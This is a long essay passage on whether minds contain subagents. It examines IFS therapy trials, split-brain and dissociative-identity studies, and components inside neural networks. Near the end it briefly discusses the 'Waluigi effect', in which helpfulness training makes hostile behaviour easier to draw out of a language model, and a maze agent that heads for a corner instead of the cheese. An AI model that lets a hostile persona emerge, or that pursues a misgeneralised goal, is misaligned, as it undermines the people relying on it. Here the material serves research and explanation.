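5. Suppose an intention must win three draws in a row. Without the manager, opening the essay would do so with a probability of (4/5)³, or 51%. With the manager voting, the probability is (4/20)³, or 0.8%, while tidying has a probability of (15/20)³, or 42%.
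6. She tidies the desk. The narrator's explanation is that she works better when it is clear.

She may never feel afraid, because the manager acts before the fear does. By Thursday night, another fear, of failing the course, may be strong enough to override the manager, and she starts writing.

Workspace research supports the general framework of this account better than its details. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed workspace theory in the 1980s, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has tested it in many experiments. In one, his team flashed words for about 30 milliseconds. When other shapes followed immediately, people didn't notice the words, but areas of the brain involved in reading still responded. When people did see the words, activity spread to parietal and frontal regions. This is good evidence that specialised processing happens outside awareness, and that conscious contents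 reach much more of the brain.

The workspace explanation is less certain. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of the theory, published a test of it with 256 participants. Frontal regions carried less information about what people saw than the theory predicted, and the predicted burst of activity when an image disappeared was mostly absent.

None of these experiments tested for managers. Other evidence supports the first step of the student's story, since people and animals learn to fear things that accompanied something bad. But Sotala took the idea of a manager from a 2017 AI paper, in which one program learned to block the actions that a human overseer would have blocked. The votes, the lottery and the rule about several steps are his own simplifications, as he acknowledges.

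A single agent could also tidy her desk instead of writing the essay. Suppose the student expects to dread opening the essay, and on Tuesday the dread outweighs the benefit of starting early. By Thursday, the prospect of failing outweighs the dread. She has only one evaluator and an unpleasant association with essays, yet she procrastinates on the same days as a student with subagents would. Sotala's *Sequence introduction* defines failing to do what one thinks best as disagreement between subagents. Under that definition, her procrastination shows that she has subagents, but only because the definition assumes it.

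### Little people or learned rules

P. J. Eby, who helps clients change unwanted habits, debated the theory with Sotala in 2019. He argued that if the parts were real agents, they would change tactics when their old ones stopped working. Instead, he sees people repeat the same useless reactions for years. He compared the source of these reactions to a lookup table, which lists what to do or feel in particular situations. On this account, a woman who escaped criticism as a child by going quiet may have stored "when criticised, go quiet" and still do it in meetings at forty, without any part of her trying to protect her.

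This table is far smaller than the one in Block's conversation machine, and a small table can be detected because it fails when circumstances change, as habit did in the rats that kept pressing the lever. To test this in the student, a friend could tidy her desk before she sits down. If she has only a rule to tidy when she has an essay to write, she should now be able to start work.

I suspect she would find something else to do, as procrastinators usually do. That counts against a table with one entry, but it isn't good evidence for a manager. The student herself could be thinking up the new distractions, like her excuses for staying in bed, and a general rule such as "when this feels bad, attend to something else" would produce one distraction after another without any cleverness.

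Eby also argued that if parts were the basic units of behaviour, therapies that never mention them shouldn't work. This argument is weaker than the first, because someone who believes in parts can reply that these therapies change parts without addressing them.

Sotala accepted much of the first argument and said that he would no longer describe the parts themselves as learning from reward. By the time of *My current take on Internal Family Systems “parts”* (Sotala, 2022), he described them as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that switch on at different times. His example is a client whose "confuser" part confuses her whenever she thinks about something unpleasant. She once happened to become confused while upset, and the confusion pushed the upset out of the workspace. Some learning process in her brain registered the relief and began to trigger confusion in similar situations.

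No little person is trying to confuse her. But Sotala adds that the brain may have stored a partial snapshot of its state when it learned the trick. If she was six at the time, "talking to the confuser" could revive some of a six-year-old's feelings and ways of thinking, so in one sense she would really be talking to a six-year-old part.

Sotala also argued that Eby's description and his own were compatible. In one, a manager watches for threats and responds to them. In the other, the brain has stored a response to certain cues and produces it when they appear. Sotala thinks the second description explains how the brain carries out the first. But if the second is complete, the manager is only a module, because it doesn't look for a new method when the response stops helping. Sotala can then keep the language of parts, but he has to give up the claim that they are literally subagents, which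 he no longer seems to want to make.

Gordon Worley, another writer on LessWrong, rejects even the division into parts. He thinks of his mind as one optimisation process with inconsistent preferences, like a box of gears that sometimes mesh and sometimes grind. He compares the parts people report to theatre masks, which can make an actor seem to become the character. A "part" is a mask that lets a person express some preferences while holding back the others. On this view, the student could play Ambition and then Laziness and learn something from both, even though neither is a real part of the student's mind.

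This fits the student well, but it fits almost anyone. Worley admits that nobody knows exactly how the gears interact, so his account gives little basis for predicting which preference will win on a given evening. It differs from Schwartz's account in what the parts can know. For Worley, Ambition and Laziness are two ways for the student to express herself, so both can draw on everything she knows, whereas Schwartz's parts can be ignorant of things the rest of her knows, such as her age.

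### Answers that surprise the client

People who practise IFS often say that a part's answers convinced them. In the discussion between Eby and Sotala, one practitioner reported that a part will answer a question in plain English, that the answer can be startling and true, and that this felt quite different from asking oneself the question or making up a character.

A single agent should have this experience too, because people are aware of only a little of what they know at any moment, and a good question can bring up something they hadn't put into words. Eby said that he sometimes learns what he thinks by hearing himself answer someone, with no parts involved.

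The answers that parts give about themselves are also hard to trust. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2024) discusses *The Others Within Us*, in which the veteran IFS therapist Robert Falconer reports that some parts claim to be demons that entered the client from outside. Alexander's impression is that this happens in fewer than one session in a hundred. Falconer concludes that the demons are real, and Schwartz wrote the book's foreword. Most readers will prefer to conclude that a voice in a session can be sincere and vivid but wrong about what it is. If so, a voice's claim to be a protective manager isn't good evidence that such a manager exists.

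Alexander notes that none of Falconer's demons has shown powers such as speaking Latin to a client who never learned it. Similarly, if an ordinary part knew something that the client could not have found out in any other way, that would be real evidence that the part had its own information. A startling insight into the client's own childhood would not count as such evidence.

### The feeling of being several

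Some people experience their parts as separate beings. Alexander's *What Is Going On In IFS?* quotes a therapist describing a man who visits his former exiles every day as if they were neighbours. The man's friend pictures himself as a ball of clay. He pinches off a part when he needs to work with it, then rolls it back in. Sotala has never met characters in his own head, only bodily sensations and "shards of desire", but says the therapy works very well for him.

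The same therapist suggests that these differences may arise because some people notice themselves inventing a part and others don't. For example, two people asked about the part that makes them procrastinate might both describe an imp. One immediately sees it casting spells, while the other notices herself thinking that procrastination is sneaky, that imps are sneaky, and that an imp would be a suitable image. Both may have invented the imp in the same way.

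The method also encourages clients to see their parts as separate. One exercise tells them to picture a part as a figure some distance away for this reason. So a client without subagents could easily come to feel that she has them, especially if she is often in conflict with herself. People with addictions readily describe a voice, which one of them calls Stan, that urges them on.

Feeling like one person also does not show that someone is one. Sotala's robot contains several processes, but its narrator has access only to the robot's actions and the intentions before them, so it describes a single agent. Whether parts are real or only a way of describing behaviour, either account can therefore explain both feeling like one person and feeling made up of parts.

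### What the trials show

IFS spread among therapists long before there was much research on whether it worked. The most striking result comes from a pilot study by Hodgdon, Anderson and colleagues, including Schwartz. Thirteen adults with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) completed 16 sessions, and a month later only one still met the diagnostic criteria. But the study had no control group. People tend to seek treatment when they are at their worst, so some would have improved anyway, and any attentive therapist might have helped.

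Later studies have mostly tested a group programme called PARTS, which combines online sessions with individual ones. Ally and colleagues report that in its first pilot, with 15 people, PTSD symptoms had fallen by 0.7 standard deviations after 16 weeks and by 0.9 after 24. Their own 2025 pilot was for people who also had problems with drugs or alcohol, and seven of the ten who started completed it. Their PTSD scores fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, or about 20 points over the 12 weeks, on a scale from 0 to 80. Neither pilot had a control group.

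In *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress*, Ally, Veltz and colleagues (2026) followed 30 patients at a community clinic, 24 of whom completed the study. PTSD scores fell by about 0.6 standard deviations, or 9 points. Patients whose self-compassion grew most, and who became better at observing their thoughts from a distance, tended to improve most. The researchers say they can't attribute any of this to the treatment because the study had no control group.

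A few randomised trials have tested internal family systems therapy (IFS). In a 2013 trial, Nancy Shadick and colleagues assigned 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis to an IFS programme or to education about their illness. The IFS group reported less pain and better physical function after treatment, and fewer depressive symptoms a year later, but no lasting improvement in anxiety. In a small 2017 trial by Shelley Haddock and colleagues, depressed female students who received IFS improved about as much as those who received established therapies, though a trial of that size could easily miss a real difference.

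Joss, Comeau and colleagues published the first randomised trial of PARTS, *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*, in January 2026. Its registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Program for Alleviating and Resolving Trauma and Stress*, lists 82 participants. The comparison group takes a course in nature-based stress reduction, which gives people similar attention without any talk of parts. Ally, Veltz and colleagues cite the trial alongside three uncontrolled studies as evidence of preliminary efficacy and large reductions in symptoms, but their summary doesn't include the key result, the difference between the two groups.

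### Why a cure would not confirm the parts

Even if a much larger trial showed that IFS cures PTSD more often than any other treatment, we would have very little reason to believe that exiles exist, though it would be an excellent reason to offer IFS to patients. The therapy asks people to recall painful memories in safety, to see their thoughts from a distance and to treat themselves kindly, and each of these could help a person with one undivided mind.

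Sotala's own explanation of a cure doesn't require agents either. When the client "talks to" her confuser, she brings an old prediction into the workspace, where processes with newer information can correct it. The correction works the same way whether the prediction belongs to a childlike part of her or is only stored information. Exposure therapy seems to do something similar for phobias, by letting people discover that the thing they fear is harmless.

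A better trial would give all patients the same exercises but have only half the therapists describe painful reactions as parts. The others could speak of memories and learned rules. If both groups did equally well, the language of parts would be optional. Schwartz acknowledged in his textbook that many IFS therapists treat parts as metaphors and still get good results.

Even if the group that heard about parts did better, that could simply be because many people find it easier to be kind to a lonely six-year-old than to a rule about criticism. Sotala thinks the therapy works better when clients treat their parts as people, though he denies that the parts are people.

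## Split brains and dissociative identities

Schwartz likens ordinary people's parts to the identities in dissociative identity disorder, but nobody has shown that a part of an ordinary client knows anything the client doesn't. Researchers can test for separate knowledge more directly in people who report several identities, and in people who have had surgery to cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. If anyone contains more than one agent, these patients are the most likely examples.

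### What the cut disconnects

The corpus callosum is a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres connecting the left and right hemispheres of the brain. Surgeons occasionally cut it as a last resort against severe epilepsy. A few smaller connections survive the operation.

In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga discovered that they could give information to just one hemisphere of such a patient. They relied on three features of the brain's wiring:

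- Anything to the left of the point where a person is looking goes to the right hemisphere, and anything to the right of it goes to the left hemisphere.
- Each hemisphere controls the hand on the opposite side, and receives touch from it.
- In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech.

In *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), the psychologist Michael Miller says that a split-brain patient with her eyes closed can name a comb held in her right hand but not in her left. But if someone asks her to use what is in her left hand, she runs the comb through her hair.

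In another experiment, the experimenter shows "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right at the same time. The patient says she saw "dog", while her left hand draws a fire. According to Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, patients never report a hot dog, although each hemisphere has processed its word correctly.

Bekir's team recently tested three patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. In one task, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient then pointed to the same spot on that hand or the matching spot on the other. One patient, TJ, was right 26 out of 26 times on the same hand but only 4 out of 30 on the other. She could feel the touches, so the failure came from the missing connection.

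When the experimenter put an object in TJ's left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing. In another task, she had to copy patterns with coloured blocks. Her left hand copied five out of six and produced a mirror image of the other. Her right hand couldn't even arrange four blocks in a square, and she said that something was wrong with her vision. Gazzaniga calls the source of such explanations the left-hemisphere "interpreter", which resembles the narrator in Sotala's robot.

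### Answers from either hand

The classical results suggest that a split-brain patient can respond to something on the left only with her left hand, and to something on the right only with her right hand or in words. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) challenged this in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness*, using extensive tests of two patients. Wherever a shape appeared, both patients could indicate its position, orientation and identity well above chance. It didn't matter whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, even when they were confident of having seen the shape. But they couldn't tell whether a shape on the left matched one on the right.

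In *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited*, Pinto, de Haan and Lamme (2017) propose that split-brain surgery divides a patient's perception but leaves a single conscious agent.

Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) reply that the hemispheres may be cueing each other through the body. Suppose a shape appears at the upper left, and the right hemisphere turns the eyes slightly towards it. The left hemisphere can detect the eye movement, so the patient can say "upper left" although no information has crossed inside the brain. Such cues work best when there are few possible answers. A single twitch, or its absence, can distinguish two answers, and three such signals in a row can distinguish eight.

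Cueing could explain how patients name a shape on the left, but it makes their failure to compare shapes puzzling, because a patient who can name both shapes should be able to compare the names. Perhaps the left hemisphere misses cues when it is busy with its own shape. The one-agent reading must also explain how one agent can identify either shape and still not know whether they match. Recording patients' eyes and faces during the task would help, because cueing requires a detectable movement.

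The time since surgery also matters. Discover reports that both of Pinto's patients had surgery decades earlier, and that Pinto's team acknowledged the patients' brains might have reconnected. Bekir and colleagues tested their three patients between six months and three years after surgery and found no sign of unified responding.

That result is less decisive than it sounds, because the patients did few trials. One of them, NR, correctly named three out of five objects in his left hand. The researchers counted this as chance performance, since someone guessing among five objects would do at least that well about one time in 17. But his score is weak evidence that no information crossed between the hemispheres. In the visual task, patients said how many fingers the experimenter was holding up and never answered with the left hand. A patient who failed on the left might therefore have had trouble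 seeing the fingers, not just naming the number.

### One centimetre of fibres

Bekir's fourth patient, BT, has a nearly severed corpus callosum. His surgeon meant to cut all of it but stopped about a centimetre short, because an artery had become dangerously congested. The remaining fibres are at the back, in a region that researchers associate with vision, so the team expected BT to be able to compare things he saw across the two hemispheres, but not things he touched.

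He passed every test. He located touches correctly in ten trials out of ten, whether he answered on the same hand or the other. In nine trials out of ten, he correctly judged whether the numbers of fingers on his left and right were the same, while NR did so in four.

Brain scans were consistent with these results. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) reported that activity in the two hemispheres remained broadly coordinated in patients with partial cuts, even when only one centimetre was left uncut. The coordination broke down only in patients with complete cuts.

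BT's brain may have rerouted signals during the six years between his surgery and the tests. Some earlier patients with similar remnants had trouble with particular senses when researchers tested them within six months. But nobody tested BT soon after his operation, so he may never have had such trouble.

BT's case gives a reason not to count agents by anatomy. If the number of agents depended on the share of fibres cut, he would be almost two people. Whether either hemisphere has information that the other can't use is a better test, and tests on BT found no such information. This doesn't prove that he is one agent, since two people on the telephone can also share everything they know, but it removes the main reason for thinking that he is two.

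### Two agents, one, or no definite number

The case for two agents is much stronger in TJ. Her right hemisphere had information that she couldn't put into words, and it guided her left hand through a puzzle that her right hand couldn't solve. Experimenters can also influence one hemisphere without influencing the other. Of the four marks of a subagent, only a goal of its own remains doubtful. When a patient says "dog" and draws a fire, both responses serve the same goal of telling the experimenter what she saw.

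Doctors have described split-brain patients whose right hand buttoned a shirt while the left unbuttoned it. This looks like a conflict of goals, but two badly coordinated movements could look the same, and a brief conflict doesn't show that either hemisphere has a lasting aim. The evidence for one would be stronger if the left hand kept finding new ways to take the shirt off.

According to the one-agent reading, the patient has one set of aims and two bodies of information. This fits daily life well, because she moves her eyes and both hemispheres see nearly everything, so most of the separation lasts only as long as the experiment. It fits the experiments less well, because the information that guides her left hand may play no part in what she says, and nothing seems to bring the two together.

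Perhaps there is no definite number of agents in a split-brain patient. Two companies halfway through a merger may have one payroll and two sales teams. "One company" and "two companies" are then both rough descriptions, and anyone who knows exactly what the companies share already knows everything that matters. The same could be true of a split-brain patient, because the marks of agency come in degrees. This seems to me the best answer for agents. Once we know which information reaches which hand, and which goals each hand serves, there is nothing more to discover about how many agents there are.

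### Agents and subjects of experience

That answer is harder to accept when the question is about experience. A subject of experience is someone who feels things, and it is natural to think that either one or two subjects feel a patient's headache.

An agent need not be a subject of experience. A chess program pursues a win and changes its plan when the plan fails, but few people think it feels anything. Two subjects might also share one body whose actions all come from a single planner. Evidence that the hemispheres act separately therefore doesn't settle how many subjects there are.

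The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues that a split-brain patient is two subjects. Joe Gottlieb, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, summarises Schechter's argument roughly as follows:

1. Each hemisphere can support conscious experience by itself.
2. The patient can't report the experiences of both hemispheres together, or use them together in reasoning.
3. So the experiences don't belong to a single point of view.
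4. There is one subject for each point of view, so there are two subjects.

Gottlieb considers the move from the second step to the third highly contentious. A person might have two experiences together without being able to use them together. In an experiment by George Sperling, people who glimpsed a grid of letters could name only a few, although they felt they had seen them all. If they did experience all the letters, experience can include more than a person can report.

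Gottlieb also doubts that we can infer experience from clever behaviour, because unconscious processes can do a great deal. Such a process might have produced the left hand's drawing of a fire. Gottlieb therefore assumes that each body houses one subject unless there is strong evidence otherwise, and so has a credence of only up to 0.1 that split-brain patients house more than one.

This figure is a judgement that depends heavily on the starting assumption. Someone who started by assuming one subject for every brain system that can perceive and act by itself would reach a much higher figure. Gottlieb gives a credence of only 0.025 to the theory that an octopus normally houses nine subjects, one for its central brain and one for each arm. There is no good evidence that an arm feels anything, although a severed arm pulls away from a pinprick and one philosopher argues that each arm is an independent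 cognitive system. An arm could therefore be a very simple agent without being a subject.

Other philosophers look for a position between one subject and two. Some hold that a patient contains two subjects only during experiments, but it is hard to believe that a second subject appears when the test begins and vanishes when it ends. Others suggest that two subjects can share some of their experiences, so that both feel a single pain.

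### What one identity knows about another

People with dissociative identity disorder report at least two identities, which may differ in name, age and manner. They also report gaps in memory beyond ordinary forgetting. Often one identity remembers childhood abuse while another says it remembers none. Some researchers trace the disorder to severe early trauma. Others think it comes from suggestion, a vivid imagination and role-playing.

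If the memory gaps between identities are as complete as patients say, each identity has private information, which is one requirement for a subagent. But patients' reports can't establish that the gaps are complete. *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally, 2012) describes several earlier experiments in which one identity learned something and researchers then tested another that reported no memory of it.

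In one study of patients with dissociative identities, the first identity learned a list of words. The patient then switched, and the second identity learned another list from the same categories. When asked for words from the second list, patients also produced words from the first. Two hours later, still in the second identity, they recognised words that only the first identity had studied. A later study found the same with unpleasant words, which counts against the theory that the amnesia exists to keep painful material out.

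Priming can reveal a memory that a person isn't trying to use. Researchers taught one identity to associate neutral words with something pleasant or unpleasant. They then asked the other identity to classify plainly good or bad words, and showed one of the neutral words just before each. A word is easier to classify when the one before it has a matching association. The associations carried over from one identity to the other.

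None of this material came from the patients' own lives, so Huntjens and colleagues adapted a test for concealed information. They recruited 11 patients and analysed the results of nine. Each patient's two identities separately answered questions about matters such as favourite foods and hobbies. Two weeks later, the identity that reported amnesia memorised three new words, then saw a long series of words that included those three and a few of each identity's own answers. It had to press "yes" for the three memorised words and "no" for everything else. People are slower to answer "no" to a word that means something to them.

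The average times for a correct "no", in milliseconds, were:

| Group | Irrelevant words | Other identity's words | Own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (9) | 462 | 487 | 491 |
| Actors imitating the disorder (23) | 471 | 497 | 525 |
| Healthy controls (27) | 449 | 452 | 480 |

The controls had no other identity, so the words in the middle column were irrelevant to them. The patients slowed down by about 26 milliseconds for the other identity's words, almost as much as for their own. But they had rated the other identity's words as no more personal than irrelevant ones.

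The study had only nine patients, and their slowing for their own words was not statistically significant. The actors slowed down too, so the test can't distinguish patients who sincerely believe in their amnesia from people who are pretending. The patients might also have recognised the words unconsciously. Huntjens's team replied that unconscious recognition should have made the words seem somewhat familiar when patients rated them. The words' average familiarity rating was a little higher, at 3.7 against 2.6 on a nine-point scale, but the difference could be due to chance. Even so, the results don't fit a complete barrier to information between identities.

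### A leaky wall

Later research suggests that much information does not pass from one identity to another. In *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory* (2021), Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues gave each of a patient's identities a different story to imagine, such as feeding ducks in a park, then tested the first identity on both stories. In the 12 patients, that identity recognised 67% of the details from its own story and 35% from the other. Healthy people who had heard only one story recognised 2% of the other, while people who had heard both recognised 88%.

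A second experiment tested whether the patients recognised tasks they had done, such as colouring in shapes or filling cups with water. They recognised 79% of the tasks they had done in the same identity and 38% of those they had done in the other.

The actors in this study had a reason to be convincing, since the best imitation would win a $50 voucher. They recognised only 1% of the other identity's story and 3% of its activities, acting out a complete amnesia that the patients did not have. This counts against the idea that the patients were simply pretending, though someone with more practice might feign a less complete amnesia.

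Marsh and colleagues favour an explanation based on what patients believe about their own memory. A patient who thinks an event happened to someone else may not search her memory for it. If the memory comes to mind anyway, she may not accept it as hers. On this account, her reports are sincere, but her memory works better than she thinks.

A game with hidden prizes could distinguish these possibilities. One identity would hide a voucher in one of four boxes, and the other could keep the voucher if it picked the right one. Over many rounds, an identity that lacked the information would succeed about a quarter of the time. If it had some access to the other's memories, it would do better, even if it felt it was guessing. A patient faking amnesia might succeed less than a quarter of the time, by avoiding the right box too often.

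### Brain scans of identities

Simone Reinders and her colleagues have found differences between identities that are hard to attribute to acting. *Fact or Factitious?* (Reinders, Willemsen and colleagues, 2012) compared 11 patients with 18 healthy women who imitated two identities. Ten of the imitators were especially prone to fantasy. Everyone listened to a neutral memory and a traumatic one in each of two identities, while the researchers measured heart rate, blood pressure and blood flow in the brain. The patients' reactions differed between identities in ways that neither group of imitators reproduced.

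*Dissociative Part-Dependent Resting-State Activity in Dissociative Identity Disorder* also reports that patterns of blood flow differed between identities, even at rest. Actors imitating the identities showed different patterns, in areas involved in mental imagery and empathy. According to the review *Functional Neuroimaging in Dissociative Disorders*, a 2016 paper by Reinders's team and the 2012 one both studied 11 patients and 18 imitators, so the two are probably not independent evidence.

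Some differences between identities are easy to imitate. In *Dissociative identity state-dependent working memory in dissociative identity disorder* (Vissia, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022), participants had to notice when an item matched one they had seen up to three steps earlier. Patients responded about 76 milliseconds more slowly in a trauma-related identity than in a neutral one, and imitators slowed by 77. But only the patients missed more matches in the trauma-related identity.

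The scans by Reinders and colleagues make it unlikely that the patients with dissociative identity disorder were merely acting in the way the imitators were. Their conclusion that the disorder has no sociocultural origin goes too far, because a short performance by healthy women is a poor substitute for years of suggestion. The imitators also had no history of trauma, so the memories they heard were probably less upsetting.

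These findings don't contradict the memory experiments. Reinders measured how patients react, while Huntjens measured what they can retrieve. A patient's reactions can change even if her memories remain available, just as a single person may hear the same story calmly one day and in panic the next.

The identities nevertheless differ in their aims, while the hemispheres of a split-brain patient seem not to. One identity may try to avoid memories that another keeps reliving. Shared memory doesn't rule out two agents with different aims, but it does remove the simplest argument for two, which was that each identity knows things the other can't find out. One agent could produce most of these results if its aims and its beliefs about itself changed sharply with its emotional state.

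The patients' own descriptions don't help much in choosing between these accounts. TJ blamed her eyesight for what her right hand couldn't do, but the cause was that information in one hemisphere couldn't reach the other. People with dissociative identity disorder describe a greater separation of memories than researchers can measure.

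## Components and personas inside neural networks

Researchers can read every number inside an artificial neural network, change one, and run the network again on the same input. They can't cut a connection in a patient's brain, watch what she does, and then restore it. This makes the claim that subagents are real parts much easier to test in a network than in a person, provided someone can say which of the network's parts might be agents.

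### Experts without aims

Some AI models seem to be built like committees. A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many separate blocks of computation, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This lets the model store more knowledge with little extra computation per token.

Despite their name, most experts don't specialize in a broad subject such as law or medicine. *RouterInterp* (2026) compared text from different sources, such as GitHub and the medical database PubMed, and found that routing depended little on the source. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found narrower specialists, including some experts that dealt mainly with front-end web code rather than code in general. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that neurons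 specific to one subject sit inside experts that serve several. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that work on every subject.

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are fairly simple modules with no aims of their own. Training adjusts them all together to improve the same predictions, whereas each network in Dulberg's simulated agent had its own reward. If the router stops sending tokens to an expert, the expert does nothing to get them back.

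### Agents as probability distributions

A network might also contain agents that don't each occupy a separate block. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) defines an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. This idea comes from active inference, a theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it favours and then acts to bring them about. A hungry agent, for example, gives a high probability to eating.

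Several agents P₁, …, Pₙ can form a composite agent. Each has a weight β, and the weights add up to 1. The composite gives an outcome o the probability

P(o) = (1/Z) · P₁(o)^β₁ · … · Pₙ(o)^βₙ,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The members still have something like a veto. If one with a positive weight gave an outcome no chance at all, the product would be zero.

Suppose two members with equal weights disagree about how to spend an evening:

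| | Cinema | Concert | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second member | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Product, each factor to the power ½ | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.1 |
| Composite (divide by 0.666) | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.150 |

In this framework, a member's utility for an outcome is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. For the first member, the cinema has a utility of log 0.8 = −0.22 and the other two options have a utility of log 0.1 = −2.30 each. Acting alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × (−0.22) + 0.2 × (−2.30) = −0.64. As part of the composite, its expected utility is 0.425 × (−0.22) + 0.575 × (−2.30) = −1.42. Joining therefore lowers its expected utility by 0.78, and by symmetry the same is true of the second member. The composite is also more likely to stay at home, with a probability of 0.15 compared with 0.1 for each member alone.

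With only two possible outcomes, two members who differ cannot both gain, because the composite's probabilities lie between theirs. If one gives staying at home a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.9, the composite gives it 0.79. The first member gains 0.08 because its favourite outcome has become more likely, but the second loses 0.25. If the members have different favourites, both lose.

With three or more outcomes, every member can gain. Suppose both members give home a probability of 0.8. The first gives the cinema 0.199 and the concert 0.001, while the second does the reverse. Each member's 0.001 sharply lowers the composite's probability for that outing, so the composite stays at home with a probability of 0.966. Both members gain 0.15. Lee and colleagues prove that groups of any size can benefit this way. They also prove that this can't happen if the composite averages its members'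 probabilities, which amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide.

This measure of welfare is odd because it counts the first member as better off when its most likely outcome becomes almost certain, even though its chance of going to the cinema has fallen from 20% to under 2%. The measure also treats predicting something as wanting it, but a weather forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance doesn't necessarily want rain. Lee and colleagues choose this utility because language models are trained to give a high log-probability to text that people wrote, but a model could learn to predict that text without wanting anything.

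### The same distribution from different members

The framework fits the way language models choose tokens. A model adds up numerical scores for each candidate token and turns the totals into probabilities. Adding scores has the same effect as multiplying probabilities, so any way of dividing the scores into a sum also divides the model into members. But a score of 5 could be 2 + 3 or 1 + 4, and the arithmetic provides no reason to prefer either division.

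Any distribution P that gives every outcome some chance can be split in infinitely many ways. With two equally weighted members, the first can be almost any distribution Q that also gives every outcome some chance, and the second is then proportional to P²/Q. Multiplying the two cancels Q, and taking the square root leaves P.

The composite that was torn between the cinema and the concert therefore needn't contain rivals. If Q gives each of the three options a probability of one third, the second member gives 0.471 to the cinema, 0.471 to the concert and 0.059 to staying at home. One member has no preferences and the other wants to go out but doesn't mind where, yet together they produce exactly the same behaviour as the two rivals.

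Lee and colleagues' conditions narrow the choice. If every member must strictly gain, both of these divisions fail, because the rivals lose and the member with no preferences neither gains nor loses. Making all the members almost identical to the composite doesn't satisfy the condition either, because at least one of them won't gain, except in special cases.

But more than one set of members can meet the conditions. A member's gain changes smoothly as its probabilities change, so if one division benefits everybody, slightly different divisions do too. For example, the couple who mostly stay at home could consist of two members who each give home a probability of 0.8, as before. Or one member could give home 0.85, the cinema 0.149 and the concert 0.001, while the other gives them about 0.790, 0.001 and 0.209, in the same order. The composite is the same, and both members still gain, by 0.12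 and 0.16.

The result also depends on how finely one divides the composite. Lee and colleagues show that splitting a member in two can make one of the halves worse off without changing what the composite does. A committee that passes their test when divided into two members may therefore fail it when divided into three.

Lee and colleagues apply the framework to the "Waluigi effect", an informal observation that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to draw the opposite behaviour out of it. (Waluigi is Luigi's unpleasant counterpart in Nintendo's games.) If training gives more weight to a benevolent member but hardly changes the composite, either an opposing member must gain weight or another benevolent member must lose it. The theorem applies only if overall behaviour hardly changes, so no offset is necessary if training makes the model noticeably kinder. They also prove that,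 for a given small change to the model, bringing out a hostile component and then suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes more than reinforcing the good component.

As Lee and colleagues make clear, none of this implies that a villain exists inside any particular network. They treat names such as Luigi and Waluigi as convenient labels for components of a probability model, and these components may not match any circuit in a real network. They have made the as-if claim far more precise, but finding out whether a network has such components requires experiments on its internal workings.

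### The mouse and the cheese

An early experiment of this kind grew out of shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, when Turner worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) explains the theory with the example of a person seeing a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, which strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time this produces a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for plans. The student might have a work shard that is strong at eleven at night and a sleep shard that is strong at six.

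In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) looked for something similar in a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves a mouse through a maze. Other researchers had trained the network by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

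The team examined about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the two destinations. Three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the team allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. This is surprising because the network receives the whole maze at once.

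Next the team looked inside the network. About halfway through, its activity consists of 128 grids of numbers, called channels, and each grid is a rough map of the maze. Eleven channels seemed to mark where the cheese was. To test this, the team replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

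The team could redirect the mouse by raising a single number out of 32,768. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. Sending it far from its usual route to the corner was harder. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the network gave each step towards the chosen square a typical probability of 0.647, which rose only to 0.695 when the team edited all eleven channels. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the team hadn't found.

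### Does the mouse have a cheese-seeking subagent?

The edited channels contain information that affects one kind of behaviour, and experimenters can alter them separately. Nobody had this kind of evidence for the student's sleeper. But a reader of an early write-up asked why the team counted such a channel as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it could just as well be a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation must eventually be made of simpler operations that aren't motivations themselves. By "cheese-seeking motivation", he meant the part of the computation that draws the mouse towards a place, usually the cheese's location.

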